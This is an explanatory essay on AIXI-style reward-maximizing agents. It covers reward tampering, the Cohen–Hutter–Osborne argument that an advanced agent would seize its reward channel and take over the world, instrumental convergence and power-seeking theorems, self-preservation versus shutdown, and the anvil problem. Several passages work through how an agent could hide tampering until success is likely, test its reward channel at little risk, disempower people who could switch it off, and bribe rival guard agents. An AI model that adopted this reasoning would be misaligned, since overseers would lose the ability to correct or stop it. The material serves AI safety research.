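With 1,000 steps left, an agent that expects to be forgiven if it fails should try to take control of the reward signal even if its chance of success is only 1 in 20. If it expects failure to lead to permanent shutdown, it should try only if that chance is more than 9 in 10.

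The example also caps the reward at 1, which leaves little room for improvement over honest work that yields 0.9. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software demonstrations of agents like AIXI, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest number the software can safely handle. If the 100-step example offered rewards that large, a chance of success of about 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> would justify the attempt.

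Designers could try to penalize the agent for tampering. A guaranteed penalty of 5 would make tampering not worthwhile over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps the penalty would have to be 95. The agent would also have to be unable to avoid the penalty, which is difficult to arrange if it arrives through the signal that the agent is about to control.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents in small experiments where they could relieve a simulated need directly instead of solving a task. The agents relieved the need directly, even though the total reward they could get from the need signal was provably capped. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting checked, so the agents wireheaded even where a calculation like the one above would have favored the task. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the need made them work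 on the task again.

The example gives the agent only one opportunity, but a real agent could work honestly until its chances improved. With 1,000 steps left, an attempt with a 0.92 probability of success would be worth about 915, compared with 900 for honest work. If working for 100 steps first raised that probability to 0.99, waiting would be worth about 976. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that an AI would hold back in this way until it had a workable plan, because people might shut it down if they discovered its tampering. Good behavior during the waiting period would therefore be weak evidence that an agent had no interest in its reward signal.

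The probability p also depends on whether other people guard the signal or try to take it back. An agent can raise p by weakening their ability to interfere. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning therefore gives agents an incentive to gain power, including power over people.

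## The argument that advanced reward-seeking agents would endanger people

A year later, Cohen and Hutter took this reasoning further with Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over the process that supplies its reward. If several assumptions hold, they wrote, such an agent "would likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences" (quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*).

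Cohen, Hutter and Osborne begin with an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on, whereas the simpler argument about reward control begins with an agent that already values the reward signal itself. AIXI must learn this because the mechanism that generates its rewards is part of its environment, as a comment under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* explains. The same is true of any agent that learns its goal from observations in an unfamiliar environment, whether or not it uses a universal prior.

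### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the paper's thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

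Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions as intended, though he did not call it impossible. A reward avoids this problem, but it has to reach the agent through some physical system. Economic statistics sent over the internet would depend on such a system, just as the camera's picture does.

Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything in the agent's history. In the **distal model** ("distal" means far from the agent), the reward equals the number on the box. In the **proximal model** ("proximal" means near it), the reward equals the number in the camera's picture. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle over why a perception is about a distant object and not the light that enters the eye. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which the reward equals the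 number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program.

Data collected while the camera works properly cannot distinguish the two models. Both predict the reward correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. An agent that initially considered the distal model ten times as likely will still do so after a million such rewards. The agent can distinguish the models immediately by putting a sheet of paper marked "1.0" between the box and the camera while the box displays 0.6.

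| | Nothing in the way | Paper in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Number in the picture | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Reward that the distal model predicts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward that the proximal model predicts | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Actual reward | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The agent discards the distal model and starts maximizing the number in the camera's image. The test can only have this result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a limit on what any reward can convey. People may send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleased them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

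For this reason, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which is commonly used when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. The term suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would solve the problem, but the agent tampers even with the magic box, which is a perfect choice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines imperfect choices. Its main result is that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy for what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical number of bits go into specifying the proxy. The result would not apply if a designer somehow supplied all those bits, but the problem of the camera would remain.

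### The six assumptions

On Hear This Idea, Cohen went through the paper's assumptions in order. In plain words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes into account what it could learn from an action.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
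4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen and Hutter restated the argument for general readers in The Decoder. They admitted that it may seem to need many assumptions, but asked readers to notice how plausible each one is. A conclusion that depends on several plausible assumptions can still be uncertain. If each of the six assumptions had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%.

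### Whether the agent would look for the source of its reward

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what earns reward and checking its guesses. He concedes that a program could perform a narrow task well without such reasoning. But he expects much economically valuable work will require an agent to learn what counts as success as it works.

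Critics dispute this assumption when they doubt that trained systems want reward at all. Cohen replied briefly on Hear This Idea that an agent that learns its goal as it acts must treat some observation as evidence about the goal, and that it could tamper with that observation.

AIXI satisfies the assumption about rational planning by definition, since its formula accounts for the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that does not satisfy it, but he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce rational planners unless developers make a special effort to avoid it. Karnofsky is less sure, writing in *Success without dignity* that modern methods of AI development are not clearly set up to produce "maximizers", and that it remains an open question whether a sufficiently capable AI has to act like one.

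### How strong a bias would prevent the test

A rational planner does not test a hypothesis that it considers hopeless. Cohen gives the example of a chess-playing agent. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game, and I get reward when the computer records a win for me". The agent would also have trouble finding an experiment to run, since it can only move pieces. Cohen expects it to assume the simpler hypothesis and play chess.

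Karnofsky suggested that the intended goal might be similarly natural for AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing. This training could give them humanlike concepts, including doing what a supervisor hopes they will do, and a small amount of reinforcement learning might then be enough to give them that goal. They would also have the concept of fooling the supervisor, but training might favor that goal less if supervisors ran basic audits. He considered this outcome plausible but still thought danger was likely by default.

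Cohen replied that even if an agent found the intended goal quite a bit more plausible, it would probably still try wireheading, just in case, if it had little to lose by testing it and a long horizon. He added that he and Karnofsky use the word "reward" differently. Karnofsky contrasts doing what the supervisor hopes with maximizing reward, whereas Cohen's agent is uncertain whether its reward is the supervisor's satisfaction or a physical signal.

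A rough calculation shows how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose an agent has a million steps left and would earn 0.9 per step by pursuing the intended goal, or 1 per step by controlling the camera's picture. If the proximal model is true, discovering this gains the agent 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 units of reward, provided that it can then take control. A test that sacrifices 1 unit of reward is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 1 in 100,000. AIXI halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, so the proximal program would have to be at least 17 bits longer than the distal one to make the test a waste.

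Cohen's reply therefore holds against a moderate bias, since an agent that considered the intended goal a thousand times as likely would still run the test. In chess, describing a planet with a computer on it surely takes far more than 17 extra bits. But an agent whose work involves cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so Cohen argues that representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

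The calculation is much more favorable to Karnofsky if testing is risky. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people would notice the experiment and shut the agent down permanently. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 900,000 = 9,000, and the test is worthwhile only if the proximal model has a probability above about 9%. An agent that considered the intended goal 20 times as likely as the proximal model would leave the camera alone. An agent with one of Leike and Hutter's bad priors would also leave it alone, because it would expect a terrible penalty for any departure from its current policy.

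Cohen thinks a highly intelligent agent could usually find an experiment with little downside. It might also learn the answer by accident. If glare on the display made the digit-reading program mistake a 3 for an 8, the agent would receive a reward that the distal model did not predict, without having done anything suspicious.

Karnofsky's suggestion also depends on how developers train their systems. He observed that the most capable models of the time had been trained mostly on text, with very little reinforcement learning, and he guessed that the situation would get worse. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a researcher in the field says that most of a trained system's capabilities increasingly come from the incentive to get reward.

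Designers could try to create a bias deliberately. One of the podcast's hosts proposed holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen pointed out that this message also needs a physical channel, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward equals the number in the picture except when someone presses the button. He thought that enough such interventions might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would be interested to see people study the idea.

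### Whether the agent could take control

An agent that wants to control a picture is dangerous only if it can act on that aim. The paper gives an example that its authors call crude, and IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* describes it. In this example, the agent persuades a human helper to build or steal a robot and program it to replace the human operator and give the agent high rewards.

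A small deception of this kind would not work for long, because people would eventually notice and switch the agent off. Cohen believes that the agent "would really have to take over the world". A host of Hear This Idea objected that this is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed, but he assumes that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to do it, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it.

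If "sufficiently advanced" means advanced enough to find such a route, the second half of that assumption is true by definition. It is then uncertain when, if ever, AI will reach that level. Cohen thought it could plausibly take another 80 years, though he did not consider that likely.

He also doubts that a weaker agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. An agent that cannot take over will lose its future reward if it does anything that looks bad, so it has good reason to behave. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise finds that an agent whose capabilities are limited tightly enough can improve on the present state of affairs, even if its proxy carries only a modest number of bits.

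The hosts also raised the possibility that an agent able to build a defense against comets would find it easier to change its own code or memory. It could set the memory cell that stores its reward to the highest value, which might seem harmless to everyone else. Cohen replied that this would not be enough under any hypothesis consistent with the agent's experience. If people could still shut down the computer, the high value might last only a day. The agent would have to stop people from interfering whether it controlled the box, the camera or the memory cell.

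### Whether people would win the contest

Cohen considers it clear that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible. People opposing the agent might have AI systems to help them, but he thinks AIs no more capable than people would make little difference. Much more capable AIs would themselves want to control their rewards if they met the first four assumptions. The most advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them if they stayed out of its way, and he sees no reason for them to refuse.

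Cohen expects two equally capable agents to cooperate too, since a single defense against comets would protect the rewards of both. He also rejects the idea of rewarding one agent for thwarting another, because the standoff would protect people only until one gained an advantage.

His reply does not address whether the guard can trust the other agent's promise. Suppose a guard receives a reward of 0.9 per step for doing its job. If it accepts the offer, it will receive 1 per step if the other agent keeps its promise and nothing if the other agent breaks it. The guard should accept only if it is more than 90% confident that the other agent will keep its promise. People could raise that threshold by rewarding guards for reporting such offers. The reply also applies only to guards that maximize long-term reward. An AI that imitated a conscientious human inspector would have no reward to secure.

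### Why maximal reward would not be enough

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that the agent would still have a use for the world's resources after it had won and its camera recorded a 1 at every step. It could not earn more per step, but it could raise the probability that its rewards would continue. Asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce those risks.

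Cohen gave a numerical example on Hear This Idea. If the agent can raise its probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, it will. At one reward per second, a million years contains about 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> rewards, so if failure would cost the agent all of them, this small improvement is worth about 28 million units of expected reward. People tend to feel that using a lot of energy is bad in itself, but an agent that only maximizes reward has no such feeling, and Cohen says it is unclear how anyone would build one in.

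People need some of that energy to grow food. In a Motherboard interview quoted by Futurism, Cohen said he would be extremely uncertain about the outcome in a world with infinite resources, but he considers competition unavoidable in a finite one. The agent would try to use all the available energy to fortify its camera, and if it won, people would have none left to survive on.

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether this conclusion depends on the camera, since any agent with a long-term goal might seek power to prevent people from interrupting it, including an agent that believed its reward came from the box. Cohen agreed that such an agent might seek power, but said it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which by assumption measures how good the world is. If the reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent that cared about the person's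 satisfaction might avoid taking over because the person would object.

The agent has a much stronger reason to harm people who can switch it off than to harm people by taking the energy they use to grow food. People who can switch it off threaten a large share of its expected reward. Once they are powerless, taking that energy might reduce its chance of failure by less than one in a million. That difference could be too small for an approximation of AIXI to detect. If the approximation's estimates could be wrong by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the argument does not establish whether it would take the last farms.

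Cohen suggested that the agent might not tamper with its own computer because an agent nearly certain of maximal reward forever would have less reason to do anything unprecedented, in case something went wrong. Rebuilding the world's energy supply around one camera would also be unprecedented, so the same caution would apply. The agent would take the last of the energy only if it expected the extra defenses to remove more risk than building them added. The argument for human extinction is therefore weaker than the argument that people would lose control, although powerless people would survive only as long as the agent had nothing to gain from their resources.

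### What would block the argument

Cohen and Hutter want researchers to design advanced agents that violate at least one of the assumptions. One way is to give the agent a short horizon, which leaves it less time to make up the reward it gives up by experimenting. With only 5 steps left in the earlier calculation, discovering that the proximal model is true would be worth at most 0.5, less than the reward the agent would give up to run the test. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room until the agent has received its last reward could make it impossible for the agent to gain lasting control. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid untried actions, including tests of the camera.

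Imitation learning trains a system to act as a person would, rather than to maximize reward. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. A less safe approach is to train an agent for reward while keeping its behavior close to a learned model of a trustworthy person. Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this constraint is not reliable for an advanced agent.

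The argument still applies when an agent learns from examples of human behavior instead of rewards, if it has to infer a goal from them. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that goal itself. It must receive the examples through some machine. It might conclude that people acted to affect the world, or that they acted to have humanlike actions entered into the machine. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would take over the machine to ensure that such actions continued to be entered. Cohen allows that the agent may be somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than to dismiss the proximal model of reward.

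In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter also proposed that governments consider legislation, such as a ban on AI agents that use a lot of computing power to make long-term plans in settings where people are present. In 2022, they thought persuasion might also work because few groups were trying to build advanced reinforcement learning agents.

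## Whether AIXI would seek power and protect itself

Cohen's agent gathers power to keep control of its reward signal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about agents with almost any goal. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would by default try to preserve themselves, preserve their goals and accumulate resources, tendencies he called "basic AI drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give the example of a machine whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the universe. It would avoid destruction because it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it.

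The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

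AIXI values only reward, so it robs the bank if doing so has the highest expected reward. It has no built-in drives. Each drive on Omohundro's list has to follow from the rewards predicted by the programs that AIXI still considers possible, and some follow much more easily than others.

### Resources and information

A free resource can't make an agent's best plan worse, since the agent can always ignore it, but real resources take time to acquire. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step and could spend 10 steps without reward building a power plant that would raise its later rewards to 0.6 per step. With 100 steps left, building yields a total reward of 54 and not building yields 50, so AIXI builds. With 20 steps left, building yields 6 and not building yields 10. The plant is worthwhile only if more than 60 steps remain. More power must also lead to more reward, and an AIXI that believed it was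 playing chess against a simple program would have nothing to acquire.

Computing power is a special case because AIXI's definition already gives it unlimited computation. A faster computer could not improve its decisions, although it might want computers to run machines that are useful to it. For the same reason, AIXI would have little motive to improve itself, and it could not represent an upgrade to its own thinking anyway. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that incentives to acquire computing power and become more rational may apply only to agents with limited resources. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to these incentives, which are on Omohundro's list, and a real machine would probably have a stronger motive to acquire hardware than AIXI does.

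AIXI seeks information when it expects the knowledge to raise its later rewards. But Leike and Hutter showed with their bad priors that this motive can be too weak to correct a mistaken prior. They mention two remedies from other research: adding a separate exploration component or making the agent optimistic about what it has not tried.

Trying to survive can also stop an agent from seeking information, although survival and information are both supposed to be convergent means. Ring and Orseau considered their survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code, in an environment that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the environment later becomes harmless, the agent will not find out.

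### A goal that cannot change

Omohundro argues that a system will try to preserve its goals because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Self-Aware Systems (2011), Omohundro's website, describes models in which he can prove that rational systems able to modify themselves will avoid changing their utility functions. This does not apply directly to AIXI, because the sum of rewards is part of AIXI's definition and nothing in the environment can edit it.

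*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents for which the question does make sense. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. A standard agent like AIXI is the special case in which the only choice is to stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then would enter the command, since the new function would give every future the maximum utility. An agent that ignores the effect on its later behavior would be indifferent between entering the command and not entering it. An agent reliably declines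 only if it foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win and judges that outcome by its current utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future in this way.

"Harmless" here means only that the agent keeps its original goal. An agent whose goal is to maximize reward can keep that goal and still seize control of the reward signal.

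People could also change which behavior they reward. AIXI would treat this like any other event in its environment. If people planned to introduce a harder test that would cut its average reward from 0.9 to 0.6 over 1,000 steps, AIXI would give up as much as 300 units of reward to stop them. If they planned an easier test, AIXI would help them. An agent with Omohundro's drive would defend its original task in both cases, whereas AIXI would favor whichever task gave it more reward.

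### Survival as continued reward

AIXI values survival only because dead agents receive no reward. Martin and colleagues define death as the point at which percepts stop arriving. The agent cannot act after that, because its policy needs a new percept to respond to. They prove that an agent like AIXI treats death like an endless state with a reward of 0, even though nobody wrote that 0 into its goal.

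The choice of reward scale therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step for 10 steps. If its designers then subtract 1 from every reward, it expects −0.2 per step instead.

| Reward scale | Total if it lives | Total if it dies now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 0 | Live |
| −1 to 0 | −2 | 0 | Die |
| −1 to 0, with death explicitly worth −1 per step | −2 | −10 | Live |

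In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the reward for death falls by that amount too, as in the last row. Martin and colleagues prove the reversal for an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If its rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

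AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying from one-sided evidence. If two hypotheses differ only in that one gives every step a 1% risk of death and the other gives none, each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, those odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000, and only AIXI's death could have raised them. AIXI would see less and less reason to protect itself from a danger that had not changed, which is one way it might destroy itself by accident. It could still believe that an action it had never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

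Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. If people tried to keep it running, it would have a reason to overpower them. It could also seize control of its reward signal and set every reward to 0, which it would value as much as death. Making the rewards negative would remove AIXI's reason to survive but not its reasons to seek power.

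### Giving up control for reward

Orseau and Ring examined a different kind of mortality in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), a companion to their paper on the delusion box. They let agents modify their own code. As they summarize the result, an agent could then become mortal because it could turn itself into something that no longer optimized its utility function.

The Simpleton Gambit is a thought experiment that tests whether an agent would deliberately disable itself. In the version in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to take anything but some default action from then on. A utility maximizer accepts the offer, and if it was mistaken about it, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

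Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent protected its code because the simpleton that might replace it would receive a reward of 0. In the simpleton gambit, the simpleton gets the high reward, so the agent gives up its code. It should accept only if it trusts the promise enough, as should a guard offered maximal reward by a rival agent. Power is useful to AIXI as a way to secure reward, and AIXI would hand over all of it to anyone who could guarantee more reward. People who could make such a promise credible could disarm AIXI, but they would need to convince an agent that could otherwise keep its power as insurance.

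### A theorem about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn Omohundro's argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions whose states the agent's actions can change. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions, and it chooses the best available plan.

Suppose the agent's utility does not depend on what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. Let u be the highest utility it can achieve elsewhere without that region's resources. If the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss, and those resources make possible a plan with utility higher than u, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region, because a plan that leaves the region alone can achieve at most u.

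The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, while the best and worst states of the region differ by 20. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because the gain of 30 exceeds anything the agent could lose there. If the states differed by 40, the theorem would not determine whether optimal plans take the resources.

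A region is not necessarily safer if the agent cares about what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, then spend that unit to flip another bit. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it burns almost everything there, as long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If it values 1s in the region, almost every bit there ends up burned or set to 1. The region's original pattern is lost in both cases.

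The model has been used to answer people who expect a powerful AI to trade with humanity or find its resources elsewhere. The agent trades only when trade yields more than force. Abundant energy in space does not protect Earth, because the agent can take energy from both. A square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the agent would leave that energy alone only if collecting it was not worth the effort.

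AIXI closely fits part of this model, because it cares about each region of the world only for its effect on AIXI's percepts. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions will turn out and that taking resources yields at least as many as it uses. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could overcome human resistance at an acceptable risk, and the answer to that is an input to the model. The extra resources must also be useful, and they might add almost nothing for an AIXI already nearly certain of maximal reward.

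The model also places the agent outside the universe, as AIXI's definition does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent death only crudely, by removing every action that has an effect, and they call such workarounds somewhat ad hoc. Their theorem supports Omohundro's claim about resources much better than his claim about self-preservation.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what an optimal agent would do under most of the reward functions it might have. In their model, the agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. The power of a state is roughly the reward that an agent starting there could obtain, averaged over the possible reward functions.

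A simple case shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two others, and it is rewarded only for the final outcome. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and in four of them the reward of 3 is in the room. If the room had nine outcomes instead of two, the best outcome would be in the room in nine-tenths of the assignments.

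Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If, after a relabeling of states, one state offers every future that another offers and some more, the first has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach, moving toward the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal. Since shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, most rearrangements favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

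The theorem has limited relevance to AIXI. AIXI has one goal, and its uncertainty is about which program produces its percepts. The universal prior weights rearrangements of rewards unequally, because some take longer programs to describe. Once AIXI has learned which outcomes are rewarded, the number of other possible arrangements has no effect on its choice. Even without the theorem, AIXI has a reason to avoid shutdown if its rewards are positive and it understands that death would end them.

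### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects to using such results to predict a catastrophe. He argues that the prediction requires agents to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Agents could find power useful, and even pursue some of it, without going that far, just as most people want money but very few want to rule the world.

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' proof about resistance to shutdown helps explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. The link to resources is only a conjecture. He adds that keeping one's options open may not require disempowering anyone, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that eliminating people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

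Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial reply to Thorstad, since their theorem is about resources directly. AIXI also has no natural point at which it has enough power, so how much it seeks depends on what threatens its rewards and what it can do about those threats. That answers Thorstad only for agents that maximize one quantity, and only in environments where taking control is worth the risk.

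His next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. Because Dreamland offers more futures than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favor going there. If Turner and colleagues accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer use the number of states to argue that it would avoid shutdown.

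The objection damages the counting argument, but AIXI chooses actions by expected reward, not by counting states. If Dreamland gives a reward of 0 per step and the outside world gives 0.5, AIXI stays outside however large Dreamland is. If Dreamland reliably gives 1 per step, AIXI goes in, and it would do so even if Dreamland were a single room.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent's behavior by considering rearrangements of its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. He gives the example that he would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. There are many crimes he could commit against her, and most rearrangements of his values would favor one of them, but this does not make him likely to commit any. He expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning to refrain from disempowering humanity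 with similar reliability.

A defender of the theorem could answer that the count shows how much training has to accomplish. If few reward functions favor accepting shutdown, designers who ignore the issue should not expect to find one by luck. This is a reasonable warning, but a prediction would require evidence about what training does, which the theorem does not supply. Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and similarly finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it might have limited use for prediction.

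Thorstad's optimism also depends on systems coming to care about the morality they learn. AIXI's definition rules that out, so AIXI would use what it learned about morality only to predict how people behave and what rewards they send.

### Empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to derive power-seeking from the structure of universal agents, and not only from its usefulness for obtaining reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent in a room with four doors leading to four distinguishable places has 2 bits of empowerment, while an agent in a room with one door has none.

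They work with Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. To its objective they add a penalty for the gap between its predictions of its own actions and the optimal policy. They then show that

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \text{gap},$$

where the agent's self-predictions are chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal agents maximize empowerment, and that they would seek power even without an immediate advantage in reward.

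The equation does not support that conclusion. Better self-prediction closes the gap, but it does not increase the empowerment term or move the agent to a place where it has more control. If an agent in the room with one door gets a reward of 1 at every step for staying put, it soon predicts its own behavior perfectly. The gap is then zero and variational empowerment is as high as self-prediction can make it, but the agent still has no control over anything and no reason to want any.

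To connect this to power-seeking, Hayashi and Takahashi say that maximizing reward often requires reaching states in which the agent has more control. This is Omohundro's argument, which they assert without proving. Their result therefore restates the learning process in terms of empowerment but adds no new derivation of power-seeking. They also imagine an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. AIXI would choose the region with more control if it expected the extra options to bring more reward later, and would have no preference if it expected the same total reward from both.

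## The anvil problem

AIXI has a reason to protect itself only if it expects its destruction to end its rewards. According to Fox's *Anvil Problem*, the argument that it would not expect this began with a comment Yudkowsky posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in March 2008. He wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would each eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", and argued that neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes.

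The "head" is the computer that runs the agent. No real computer could run AIXI, so the argument applies either to a hypothetical robot with unlimited processing power or to AIXItl and other approximations.

AIXI runs an experiment only when the expected gain in reward exceeds the expected loss. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step with 1,000 steps left, and assigns a 2% probability to a program under which dropping the anvil raises the reward to 1 on every later step. If AIXI expects to go back to work after a failed test, the test loses it only one step's reward, 0.5. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × 999, or about 10, so AIXI drops the anvil. If it knew that the anvil would destroy it, it would expect to lose all 500 units of remaining reward and would leave the anvil alone.

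The problem also affects the argument that AIXI would resist shutdown, because an agent that does not expect death to end its rewards has no reason to avoid being switched off.

### Why experience might not teach AIXI that it can die

Bensinger developed Yudkowsky's argument in two posts in 2014, the second titled *The Problem with AIXI*. He calls the mistake "immortalism" and distinguishes it from preference solipsism, which means that AIXI's preferences concern only its own inputs.

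The mistake begins in AIXI's formula, which values the plan of dropping the anvil by assuming that the same calculation will still choose the best action in every later cycle. Fox objects that a real machine could break or contain bugs. AIXI's hypotheses cannot correct the assumption, because they are programs that turn actions into percepts and do not describe how AIXI chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's policy as fixed, meaning that nothing in the environment overwrites it.

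Evidence cannot fill this gap, because AIXI learns only by discarding programs, and no program in its class contains AIXI. AIXItl's hypotheses likewise cannot include a program as large as AIXItl itself. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, suggests a scanner that reports the states of the machine's transistors as percepts. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories.

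People learn that they can die by watching others die, because they consider themselves the same kind of thing as those others. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI cannot draw this inference even from an identical twin. If an anvil crushed the twin, the survivor would see some new images and continue to receive percepts.

Bensinger does not claim to know what AIXI would expect after the anvil landed. An AIXI that had only ever been in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect to see more clearly without the camera. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body was gone.

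### Whether death is the more complicated hypothesis

AIXI could avoid the anvil without understanding death if it gave enough weight to programs that predict a disaster. Bensinger argues that it would give them too little. Suppose two programs fit the whole history. One predicts more of the same, and the other has an extra instruction to print blanks forever once the anvil lands. That instruction makes the second program longer, so AIXI gives it less weight.

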